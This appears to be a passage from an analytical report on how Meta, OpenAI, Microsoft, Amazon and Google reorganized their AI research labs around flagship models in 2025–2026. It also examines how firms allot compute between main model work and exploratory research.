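On October 22, 2025, Wang told staff that Meta would cut about 600 jobs from the division, across FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams. TBD Lab lost nobody and kept hiring, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). Meta confirmed the cuts the same day. Nusca (2025), in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*, noted the contrast between the cuts and the hiring. In the preceding weeks, TBD Lab had recruited a researcher from OpenAI and a co-founder of Thinking Machines, a rival startup.

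The division had just under 3,000 employees afterwards, Buntz reported, so Wang had cut roughly one job in six. At least 318 of those jobs were at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, California. The company immediately cut off the affected employees' access to internal systems and set November 21 as their last day. It offered 16 weeks of severance, plus two weeks for each year of service. Wang encouraged them to apply for other jobs at Meta and expected most to find one. The number of people who left the company may therefore have been much smaller than the 600 jobs cut from the division.

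Wang argued in the memo that a smaller team would need "fewer conversations" to reach a decision and that each remaining person would carry more responsibility. CNBC's sources said that people inside Meta considered the AI unit bloated and that Wang's new organization had inherited teams that were too large. SiliconANGLE suggested that Meta might also have wanted to save money. This was probably a minor consideration, since Meta was about to spend some $70 billion in a single year, largely on data centers, and was offering individual researchers nine-figure pay packages.

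Wang's reasoning applies better to teams training one large model than to most research at a lab like FAIR. The people training a large model have to agree on its design, its data and its use of thousands of chips, so each extra person can slow everyone down. But a group studying robotics and a group studying speech can each make their own decisions, and closing one doesn't help the other decide faster. FAIR's size would slow Meta down mainly where the lab had to share chips or coordinate with the model program, and the August reorganization had just increased the need to coordinate.

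Nobody outside Meta knows how much of the cut fell on FAIR. Neither Axios nor Buntz reported how the 600 job cuts were divided among the three teams, though Buntz described the lab as "being scaled back significantly". The Financial Times had put FAIR at around 1,000 employees in the spring, and since then the lab had lost its multimedia team and taken in people from AGI Foundations. It could have lost fifty people in October or several hundred. Some of those cut may have joined FAIR only in August, from the team that made Llama 4. Wang's choice of which team to protect is known, and it is better evidence of FAIR's standing than the total number of cuts.

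### FAIR under Fergus

The lab still existed a year later but had less public presence. LeCun had left to found a startup, AMI Labs. Fergus was still in charge in June 2026, and the August 2025 memo remained the clearest public statement of what Meta wanted from FAIR. The estimate of 1,000 employees, made before the cuts, appears to be the latest public figure for FAIR's size, so claims that the lab has recovered or nearly vanished are guesses.

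FAIR's recent output is also hard to judge from outside, partly because Meta imposed an additional review on the lab's research, which annoyed some of its members, according to Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. In July 2026 Meta published *Reimagining Independence*, about a University of Pittsburgh project on robots that assist people with disabilities. The project uses two families of Meta vision models, SAM and DINO. SAM picks out objects in images, and DINO grew out of the self-supervised research that FAIR pursued for years without a product in mind. The project shows how exploratory research can be useful in ways its funders did not plan for. But both families date from before the reorganization, so their continued use is little evidence of what FAIR has started since.

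In June 2026, Chow (2026) reported in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* that Dawn Song, a computer security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, was joining Meta Superintelligence Labs as vice-president of AI research. Pineau had held almost the same title while she ran FAIR, so readers could easily have assumed that Song was taking over FAIR.

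Song had not. Meta hired her along with the two other founders of Virtue AI, a security startup, and part of its staff. She said she would help shape Meta's work on AI safety and security. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) cited an internal post that put Song and her co-founder Bo Li under Friedman, the head of products and applied research. Only the third founder, Sanmi Koyejo, reported to Fergus. Song therefore had a senior research title but no authority over FAIR.

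The arrangement lasted little more than three months. On October 2, Meta said it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI, and blamed clashing work styles (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). A company spokesperson said Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), a Korean report on the same news, names Song among the June recruits. Neither report says what happened to her individually, but she presumably left with the others.

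### Muse as a test of the reorganization

Over the summer of 2025, Wang's team reportedly abandoned Behemoth, the large model Meta had been training, and started over instead of trying to repair Llama. The first result was Muse Spark, which Meta released around April 2026, about a year after Llama 4. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark the company's "most credible AI model yet" and also described early research difficulties and internal politics. The article was based on interviews with current and former employees and with associates of Wang.

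Meta then improved the model quickly, releasing Muse Spark 1.3, the fourth version in five months, on September 2. Its most powerful setting, available only to Meta's partners, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models from Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Google, still in its slump, ranked well below Meta, which outsiders had pitied eighteen months earlier.

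Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in the United States on September 8, and it soon became the most popular free app in Apple's store, with more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. In October the company released Muse Wonder, the first of its new models that it called frontier-class, along with a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. The stronger version scored 56 on the index, level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) places it between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 53, and Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

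Only scores from the same date are comparable, because Artificial Analysis revised its index between September and November. Muse Spark scored 62 in September, before the revision, and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave the standard Muse Wonder 44 in November, after it. Meta's position did slip somewhat in the autumn, and by mid-November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the first three places.

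Meta also did well with a small model, which matters to a company that offers its products to billions of people. Muse Ember, released in November, matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on the index at about a third of the cost per task (14 cents versus 41). It outperformed similarly priced models when Artificial Analysis tested it inside Meta's own coding program. Its main weakness was factual knowledge. It answered only 21% of the questions on one test correctly, mostly because it declined to answer 64%, though it also made up fewer answers than Claude Haiku.

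The reorganization worked by the standard Zuckerberg set. In about 17 months, Meta went from a model that embarrassed it to Muse, which placed near the top of an independent ranking. That is evidence against the view that breaking up the old organization was pointless. Google's record since its merger has also been good at times, but Meta started from further behind and moved faster.

It is hard to tell which part of the reorganization produced the better model, because a company that spends as much as Meta can buy a much better one without changing its research lab. Meta hired more than 50 researchers and engineers from rivals and put new people in charge. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, warned Wang at the end of 2025 that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta expected to nearly double its capital spending, from $72.2 billion in 2025 to between $130 billion and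 $145 billion in 2026.

The cuts at FAIR probably contributed little to the first Muse Spark. TBD Lab had its staff and new direction by the summer of 2025, and the model came out only about six months after the October cuts. Shrinking FAIR could have helped by freeing chips or shortening arguments over them, but Meta has not disclosed whether it reallocated any compute.

Alternatively, FAIR may have fed its research into these training runs, as it was supposed to. If so, Wang would have to admit that Muse drew on the work of the lab he cut, and those who mourn FAIR would have to admit that the "innovation engine" was more than a slogan. Meta has not said which of FAIR's ideas, if any, went into Muse. Outside researchers cannot easily find out, because the Muse Wonder models, unlike the early Llama models, are proprietary.

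## Similar reorganizations at other firms

Like Google and Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have moved people or compute toward their main models, though their methods have generally differed. None of the three merged two research labs of comparable size, as Google did. OpenAI mostly changed which projects got chips. Microsoft built a new model team, left its old research lab alone for ten months, and then took a group from it. Amazon opened a lab for long-term research and closed it within two years.

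### OpenAI: less for work outside language models

OpenAI itself began as a research lab and had no separate lab to absorb. It released ChatGPT in 2022 as a research preview. By early 2026, some 800 million people used the chatbot, and OpenAI had to earn enough to justify a $500 billion valuation.

*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, cites ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits. Several people close to the company said researchers who didn't work on language models often got no credits, or too few to test their ideas. Every researcher at Google Brain had received some credits, whereas an OpenAI executive could stop a project before it started.

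The teams behind OpenAI's video and image models, Sora and DALL-E, felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. The company also reorganized teams around the chatbot, but the report does not name the teams or their new managers. The known chain of command included Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki's doubts about one long-term project were part of why a vice president resigned.

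Competition was the main reason employees gave. By the time Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in December 2025, the company faced competition from Anthropic's progress in programming as well as Gemini 3. A former employee said that such an expensive race often forces companies to stick to what they know best. If so, Google's success with its merged lab may have helped narrow research at OpenAI.

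Chen rejected the employees' account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that it included "hundreds of bottom-up projects". He also argued that releasing products improves research, because researchers get feedback sooner.

Chen and his critics could both be right. A five-year program to improve language models is long-horizon research, and OpenAI could use most of its chips for it while refusing credits to someone working on a different kind of model. Hundreds of bottom-up projects could also share a small fraction of the compute. Chen gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to exploratory research. The employees were anonymous, and people who are denied resources are likely to think the decision unfair. But their complaint about credits is specific, and Chen's reply did not address it.

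*OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese article about executive departures at OpenAI, reports that by July 2026 the company had gone further, downgrading or closing projects in video generation, hardware and AI for science and putting more weight on revenue and business customers. It attributes much of this to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business until she stepped down for health reasons. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also put safety and research under a single new vice president that July.

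Some of these cuts were to products rather than exploratory research. A company may drop a video generator or a hardware device for ordinary commercial reasons. The science program is a better example of what the employees feared in February, though it too had a stated purpose.

Some investors would not mind if OpenAI did less research. Jenny Xiao, a venture capitalist and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that the company's advantage now lay in its users' habits, which competitors would find harder to take away than a technical lead. That advantage might give OpenAI the security to fund open-ended work, as Google once did, but in Xiao's view a company with loyal users needs new discoveries less.

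### Microsoft: a new team, then a transfer from the old lab

In March 2024, Microsoft announced a new division for AI products, Microsoft AI, separate from its large existing research organization, Microsoft Research. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and of the startup Inflection, would run it and report to Satya Nadella, the chief executive (Microsoft, 2024). The division took charge of the Copilot assistant and other consumer products, along with some research. Karén Simonyan joined at the same time as chief scientist.

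Microsoft could not at first build a flagship model of its own. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence independently and limited how much computation it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). After the two companies renegotiated, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead, on November 6, 2025. Simonyan and other senior researchers from Microsoft AI moved to the new work. Suleyman wanted to build safer, more human-centered models, and told Axios he was looking for people with "more fundamental research capabilities" (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025).

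The team at first drew on the product division and outside hires, and Microsoft Research stayed where it was. In March 2026 Nadella separated the model builders further from the products. He put the consumer and business versions of Copilot under Jacob Andreou, which freed Suleyman to concentrate on models, as Reuters' *Microsoft unifies Copilot commercial and consumer product teams in unit rejig* (2026) explained. GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure elevating former Snap exec* said the change narrowed Suleyman's role. Google had done nearly the opposite in 2024, when it gave Hassabis the Gemini app.

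By August, Ali Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team. He told Foley (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026) that the long-term mission was self-sufficiency, meaning Microsoft would build its own frontier models and tune them for particular industries.

In early September Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people, from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI. John Langford, a machine learning researcher who helped found the group, described its history in *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026). After ChatGPT came out, he concluded that a researcher working alone could no longer compete, because one person would finish too late and could not build comparison systems strong enough to show that a clever idea was an improvement. So in 2023 he and several colleagues organized larger joint projects inside the lab. Neither managers nor individual researchers entirely controlled the agenda,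 and disagreements could be hard to settle.

The group built AutoGen, software that coordinates several AI agents, and Fara, an agent that operates a computer. Langford and others in New York studied more basic questions. They developed a new training objective, a better method for adjusting a model's weights during training, and a version of the transformer that becomes more capable by reusing its own computations. The group was often badly short of compute.

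Langford could see a case for the transfer. Microsoft AI was much larger, and each group was ahead of the other in some areas. He also knew of at least four separate efforts at Microsoft to build software for training models, the kind of duplication Dean had complained about at Google. But he found the outlook of Microsoft AI's leaders, who had come from Inflection, incompatible with his own. He wrote that their philosophy was "scaling, and aggressively not research".

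Langford did not think the preference for scale over research was irrational. Bigger models make better predictions, and businesses can forecast the returns on scale much more easily than the returns on research. March had made the same point about exploitation in 1991. But Langford objected that a better design can also save a great deal of money, according to O’Shei's (2026) summary in *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research*. A recursive transformer might need half the computation for the same ability. If that estimate is right, neglecting such work would be expensive for a firm trying to supply its own models.

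Langford left, as did several of the group's founders. O'Shei writes that Microsoft dissolved AI Frontiers, but Microsoft Research maintained that the group would continue its work in the new structure, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). Two months after the transfer, it was too early to know whether the remaining researchers would keep their projects. Langford's post gives one side of a dispute. It is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's wish to hire people who could do fundamental research, though Suleyman may have meant research into training large models.

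### Amazon: a lab for long-term bets that lasted 19 months

Amazon already had a group, called the AGI organization, building its Nova models. In December 2024, it took the unusual step of adding a lab in San Francisco for what it called "long-term research bets". David Luan, who had criticized Google Brain's credit market, ran the lab. Amazon had just hired him and several dozen colleagues from the startup Adept.

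The lab's design addressed the problem Luan had described at Google. Amazon would keep the staff small to give each person as much compute as possible, and each team would have the autonomy to pursue risky, long-term research. But the lab's researchers had less freedom than those at Google Brain because they had a fixed goal of developing agents that could act in the digital and physical worlds. They could choose among several approaches, including combining language models with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and building world models, which predict how an environment will change.

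A year later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reorganized the work around the lab. In a memo published in December 2025, he put the AGI organization, the company's chip designers and its quantum computing group under Peter DeSantis, who had spent 27 years at Amazon and would report directly to Jassy. Rohit Prasad, who had led the AGI organization, was leaving. Pieter Abbeel, who had announced the San Francisco lab with Luan, took over the team that builds the base model.

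Jassy argued that Amazon often starts new businesses wherever a customer first needs them and later decides where they belong. He also expected gains from designing models, chips and cloud software together. He wanted groups with different jobs to coordinate their work, whereas Pichai had wanted to end duplication in 2023. The quantum group, whose research will take years to judge, gained a boss with direct access to the chief executive, but shared him with two businesses that needed results much sooner. Jassy did not promise the group a budget in the memo.

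In June 2026, DeSantis admitted that Amazon's models "haven't been at the frontier", but he hoped to close the gap within a year with the help of Amazon's own chips and data (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). In July, the company cut an undisclosed number of jobs in the AGI organization. A spokesperson said Amazon was "sharpening our focus" on what mattered most to customers (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*).

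Amazon confirmed to GeekWire that the San Francisco site closed as part of those cuts. The lab had about 80 people at its peak, but Luan and more than a dozen others from Adept had already left. Nova Act, the lab's web-browsing agent, remained on sale, and Abbeel's team continued working.

Amazon also stopped developing most of the Nova line, including its two high-end models and its image and video generators. Some employees called this "KTLO" mode, for "keep the lights on", because existing customers would still get support (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). Amazon moved the resources to one new frontier model under Abbeel. It told Reuters that it was still investing in the Nova models its customers relied on (quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat, *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*).

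The new model, Ergo, came out on December 1, 2026, and customers can download and modify it. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 21.3% on a test of scientific work, compared with 67.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

Amazon puts the most trust in tasks from its own businesses that it kept out of the training data. On the software tasks in that set, Ergo scored 65.4%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5 and 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Halfway through the year DeSantis had given himself, Amazon had therefore passed its competitors' previous models but still trailed their current ones by a wide margin. Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri told Herrera (2026, *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*) that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog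 anyone".

Ending work on other large models probably helped Ergo, since those models needed similar specialists and chips. Closing a lab of 80 people or fewer probably mattered much less to a company that planned to spend $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Amazon kept working on agents, the lab's main subject, because it built Ergo to run them. But it lost a separate team that was allowed to try approaches that might fail. Nineteen months was too short to judge a long-term project, although the lab had also lost its leader, and Amazon may have doubted that it could continue without him.

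### Where a separate lab survived

Microsoft Research from 2023 to 2026 is the best counterexample to the general trend. While Google was merging its labs, Microsoft let its researchers create AI Frontiers within Microsoft Research, and then kept Microsoft Research outside Microsoft AI for two and a half years. Langford thought AI Frontiers did pioneering work for its size, so a lab could focus its work in response to ChatGPT without letting a flagship model program set its agenda.

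Microsoft could do this partly because OpenAI supplied its main models, so it had no large training run of its own that needed the lab's people. Ten months after it formed a team to build frontier models, it moved AI Frontiers. The timing fits what happened at Google and Meta, where executives began claiming researchers once the firm had a model to defend, but it does not prove that forming the team caused the move. Microsoft Research still existed after the transfer, though Stiffler (2026) reported in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* that its former head was leaving the company.

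Google Research also survived as a separate organization, but Google took away its large-model work. Both cases suggest that a firm may leave researchers alone for years if their field is far from its main model, but that those who work on language models or agents are more likely to be reorganized.

Each of the five firms gave its main model more people, compute or authority, and none responded to competition by giving exploratory researchers a larger protected share. But five firms are too few to establish a rule, and all five are American, so they provide little evidence about labs in China. Reporters are also more likely to write about a lab that a company breaks up than one it leaves alone.

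The reorganizations fall into four types. In a full merger, the firm puts separate groups under one leader. In a demotion, researchers stay but lose authority or resources to the main model. A firm can also build a new unit beside the old lab, or break up a central group and distribute its staff among other teams. Among the five firms, the only example of a break-up is at Meta, and it is partial because some of the staff went to research and infrastructure instead of products. Several firms used more than one method.

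| Type | Firm and date | Groups affected | New chain of command | Stated reason | Exploratory work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | Google, April 2023 | Google Brain and DeepMind | Hassabis, then Kavukcuoglu from August 2026, under Pichai | Faster progress, pooled compute | Continued in part; Google Research stayed separate with a narrower job |
| Full merger | Amazon, December 2025 | AGI organization, chip design, quantum computing | DeSantis, under Jassy | Designing models, chips and cloud software together | San Francisco lab closed in July 2026; quantum group kept |
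| Demotion | Meta, 2024–2025 | FAIR | Fergus, under Wang | Better coordination, then feeding research into the main model | FAIR survived, with cuts of unknown size |
| Demotion | OpenAI, 2025–2026 | Teams outside language models | Chen and Pachocki, under Altman | Competition, according to staff; Chen denied neglecting long-term research | Staff reported refused credits and closed projects |
| New unit beside the old lab | Microsoft, November 2025 | Senior researchers from Microsoft AI; AI Frontiers followed in September 2026 | Suleyman, under Nadella; Farhadi led the team by August 2026 | Building its own frontier models | Microsoft Research survived; the future of AI Frontiers' projects is disputed |
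| Break-up (partial) | Meta, August 2025 | AGI Foundations, which had run Llama | Product, infrastructure and FAIR managers, under Wang | Greater speed over the long term | Little direct effect, since the group built models; FAIR took in some of its staff |

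## How pooled compute changes which research gets done

After a reorganization, a researcher may keep the same job and research problem but be unable to work on the problem, because experiments need chips and someone else now decides who gets them. OpenAI staff described this when they complained of being refused compute credits.

A company can pool its chips without centralizing decisions about how to use them. Before Google merged its labs, Google Brain's researchers shared a fleet of chips, but each chose how to use their own compute credits. The merger combined the labs' compute and also gave fewer people the final say over it. The case for sharing hardware is much stronger than the case for having one group choose every project.

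### How a firm allots its chips

In any month, a firm has a fixed number of working chips. It often has to buy capacity before it knows how much its customers will need, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. Over longer periods the stock grows quickly. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. But demand grew too, and in early 2026 every major model developer had less compute than its researchers wanted, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*.

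Several groups ask for the same chips. Engineers need them to train the next main model, product teams need them to serve users, and researchers need them to test ideas. Leaders must then rank the requests. They could do so by price, as Google Brain did, or by revenue, seniority or scientific promise. In a flagship model program, the natural rule is to rank projects by how much they should improve the main model for the compute they use:

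score = (chance of success × gain to the main model if it succeeds) ÷ compute required

Firms don't publish such formulas, and leaders probably decide less precisely, but an example with invented numbers shows which projects the rule favors. Suppose one team wants 10 units of compute to test cleaner training data, with a 50% chance of raising the model's score by one point. The expected gain is half a point, or 0.05 points per unit. Another team wants 10 units to test a new kind of neural network, with a 5% chance of a 20-point gain. The expected gain is one point, or 0.1 per unit, so the second project ranks higher.

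The rule therefore doesn't exclude long shots, but nobody can measure a 5% chance. If a skeptical manager puts it at 2%, the new network scores 0.04 and ranks below the data project, whose odds people can estimate from similar work. A machine learning project on smell scores zero however likely it is to succeed, because it wouldn't improve the main model.

Long-term research projects also have to win their compute again each time the company reallocates it. One engineer told Fortune (2026) that when something at Google performs badly, the company's usual solution is a huge reorganization and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". A five-year project with a 20% chance of losing its chips each year would have about a one-in-three chance of keeping them to the end.

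Leaders who rank requests one at a time can also fund many projects that depend on the same idea. Each project may look good, but if the idea is wrong, they will all fail.

### Competition for chips at Google and Meta

By May 2026, researchers at Google sometimes felt they were losing compute to paying customers, according to the Bloomberg report in The Star. The search and cloud businesses wanted the same chips. Inside Google DeepMind, access to compute influenced which projects researchers pursued, which leaders they aligned with and how fast they worked. A researcher who needed a leader's support to get chips had a good reason to pick a problem the leader liked, so leaders could redirect research without ordering anyone to change subjects.

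Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, told Bloomberg that "every TPU has three suitors" at Google, and that a speculative project was at a disadvantage against a paying customer. Google replied that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute and that the whole industry was short of it. The Next Web noted that Google did not dispute Bloomberg's account of competition inside the company.

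But customers didn't always get the compute they wanted. Woo and Liu report in *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* that the shortage also forced Google Cloud to turn down deals. Researchers complaining to a reporter would naturally notice their own losses more than the cloud division's.

Outsiders can only estimate how Google divides its chips. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of its machine learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Using that figure, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind used 46% of the company's working AI chips at the end of the year, with a plausible range from 32% to 67%. The estimate includes chips that serve Gemini to users, some of which are in Google Cloud's half. SemiAnalysis nonetheless blamed the lab's decline in 2026 on poor compute allocation and departures from the reinforcement learning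 teams. If both are right, Google DeepMind declined partly because it allocated a very large supply of compute poorly.

Meta's research and product teams had to compete for chips with each other and with the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Those systems support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs had about half of Meta's working AI chips at the end of 2025, but the share could be anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

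Zuckerberg had promised the new division "by far the greatest compute per researcher". That is an average, so compute could still differ greatly between the division's teams. Epoch AI's figure covers both TBD Lab and FAIR, so it can't show whether FAIR's researchers benefited.

Consolidation did not cause these shortages. Two separate Google labs would still have had to compete with search and cloud customers for chips, and each would have had less influence than the merged unit that makes Gemini. A merger might therefore bring research more chips overall while leaving fewer for researchers whose work has little to do with the main model.

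### How much goes to experiments

The best public estimates suggest that a flagship model program spends most of its compute on work other than the final training run, the run that produces the released model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on serving users. Final training runs cost only about $500 million.

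Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending before going public. They estimated the cost of each final run from the number of calculations it required, the likely efficiency of the chips and the price of renting them.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
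|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models the companies never released. A company that trails the leaders should be able to copy what works and skip some experiments, which could explain MiniMax's higher share. But Z.ai also trailed the leaders and spent about the same share on experiments as OpenAI, so Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion.

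The OpenAI estimate relies on documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included forecasts for the last months of the year. It also measures spending rather than calculations. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than a carefully prepared final run does.

Even so, final runs used so little of the budget that OpenAI could have done a great deal of other research. But the annual figure doesn't show how much a single run can crowd out while it lasts. In 2024, the run for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, probably occupied a large part of the company's chips for months. Epoch AI estimates that it used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for roughly three to five months. OpenAI's entire fleet was equivalent to about 103,000 H100s at the start of that year and 386,000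 at the end.

Most of the other spending probably didn't go to exploratory research either, since many experiments only refine the next main model. The $4.5 billion OpenAI spent outside final runs is therefore the most it could have spent on exploratory research, and the actual amount may be much lower.

Research took nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute in 2024. The company later split its compute about evenly between research and serving users. Spending on research compute still rose to about $8 billion in 2025, because the total budget more than doubled. Researchers outside the main program could have ended up with less compute than before only if leaders spent that increase elsewhere.

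A firm could settle such questions by publishing how much compute each kind of work receives. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies disclose this, and gives some of the company's own figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026. Anthropic cautioned that this share does not measure total effort, because safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The same caution applies to exploratory research, but neither Google nor Meta appears to have published any figure for it.

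### Nelson's case for parallel research

Economists were studying a similar problem long before AI labs had to allocate chips. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, asked whether the U.S. Air Force should pay several teams to develop competing designs for the same purpose, even though it needed only one. If nobody knows which design is best, early work on each one provides information. The Air Force can fund several at first, drop the weaker ones as it learns more, and pay for the expensive stage of development only for the winner.

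In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that trying several approaches in parallel makes most sense when the technical advance is large, people are very unsure which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the full system. He developed the argument in a 1961 paper. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) found that supporting more approaches is more worthwhile when the benefits of success are larger and each approach is less likely to work. He also found that trying some approaches in parallel and others in turn was more profitable than relying on parallel efforts alone.

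AI research clearly meets Nelson's conditions about large advances and uncertainty. It meets the condition about cheap prototypes only if testing an idea on a small model can show that it will work in a large one.

Nelson's argument also supports exploration only in the choice of method. The Air Force chose the goal, so the head of Gemini could follow his advice by funding five approaches to coding. A better argument for letting researchers choose their own problems comes from Nelson's (1959) survey of writing on invention. He observed that organizations generally control research more loosely when they seek a greater technical advance, apparently because they recognize how uncertain major inventions are.

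### Ten small projects or one large one

Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute and gives 10 units each to ten projects. Each has a 5% chance of success, and the results are independent. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

If the firm pools all 100 units in one project, it does better only if ten times the compute makes success at least eight times as likely, raising the project's chance from 5% to more than 40%. Pooling is usually a mistake when projects can succeed with little compute.

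Now suppose that no project can succeed with fewer than 50 units. The same ten projects would all fail, however good their ideas. The firm has to concentrate its compute, though it should still fund two projects with 50 units each rather than one with 100. If each has a 5% chance of success, the firm has nearly a 10% chance of at least one success. Large language models fit this case, which is why Google Brain's credit market worked so badly for them.

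Finally, return to projects that need 10 units, but suppose that all ten depend on one assumption that is false half the time. When it is true, each project has a 10% chance of success. When it is false, every project fails. Each one still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.90^10) ≈ 33%.

Funding more projects that share the assumption helps less than funding independent ones. Twenty independent projects would give the firm a 64% chance of at least one success, while twenty that share the assumption would give it only 44%, and adding more could never raise that above 50%. A firm in this position should fund some projects that reject the assumption, even if each looks slightly worse on its own.

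When one group chooses all the research, whoever owns the chips, every team that accepts its priorities can miss the same opportunity. Google's neglect of coding while it defended its search business may be an example.

However, good leaders can make a shared assumption worthwhile. If the assumption in the example were true more than about 62% of the time, the ten related projects would do better than ten independent ones with a 5% chance each. So the case for independent choices is weaker when leaders know the subject well.

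Separate labs don't guarantee independent choices either. Until 2022, much of the field used a rule called Kaplan scaling to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* recounts that the rule was wrong and led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they learned from. DeepMind corrected the rule with its work on Chinchilla. Google still had two labs at the time, which helped in that one of them questioned what others had accepted, but many separate companies had shared the mistake for two years.

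Firms can also combine the two approaches. Suppose success needs 50 units, but researchers can test an idea with 5. The firm uses 50 units to test ten ideas and puts the other 50 into the most promising one. If each idea has a 5% chance of being sound and the tests always identify a sound idea when there is one, the firm has a 40% chance of success, four times as high as if it chose two large projects blindly. If the tests identify a sound idea only half the time, the chance falls to 20%, still twice as high. Testing stops being worthwhile when it identifies a sound idea less than about a quarter of the time.

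Dean's and Hassabis's arguments for pooling Google's chips were about the stage of this process that needs the most compute. Neither argument implies that the people who run the large project should also choose the ten small projects.

### Do small experiments predict results at scale?

Jared Kaplan, for whom the mistaken scaling rule was named, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI defines such progress as better algorithms or data that let developers reach the same level of ability with less training compute. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations. Outsiders had usually overestimated how many calculations the training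 took.

If better methods have contributed more than larger runs, a firm that stops testing ideas so that it can enlarge its final run is probably making a bad trade. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with this because researchers need chips to find better methods.

Kaplan's evidence also comes from Anthropic, a company organized around one family of models. Much of its progress may have come from people whose job was to improve Claude. His evidence supports running many experiments, but it doesn't show that researchers must choose their own problems for those experiments to be useful.

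The value of many small tests depends on how well they predict what happens in a large model. They can predict a lot when the method is familiar. Researchers can train several small models, measure how loss, or how poorly a model predicts text, falls as compute rises, and extend the curve to larger models. Kaplan says they can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

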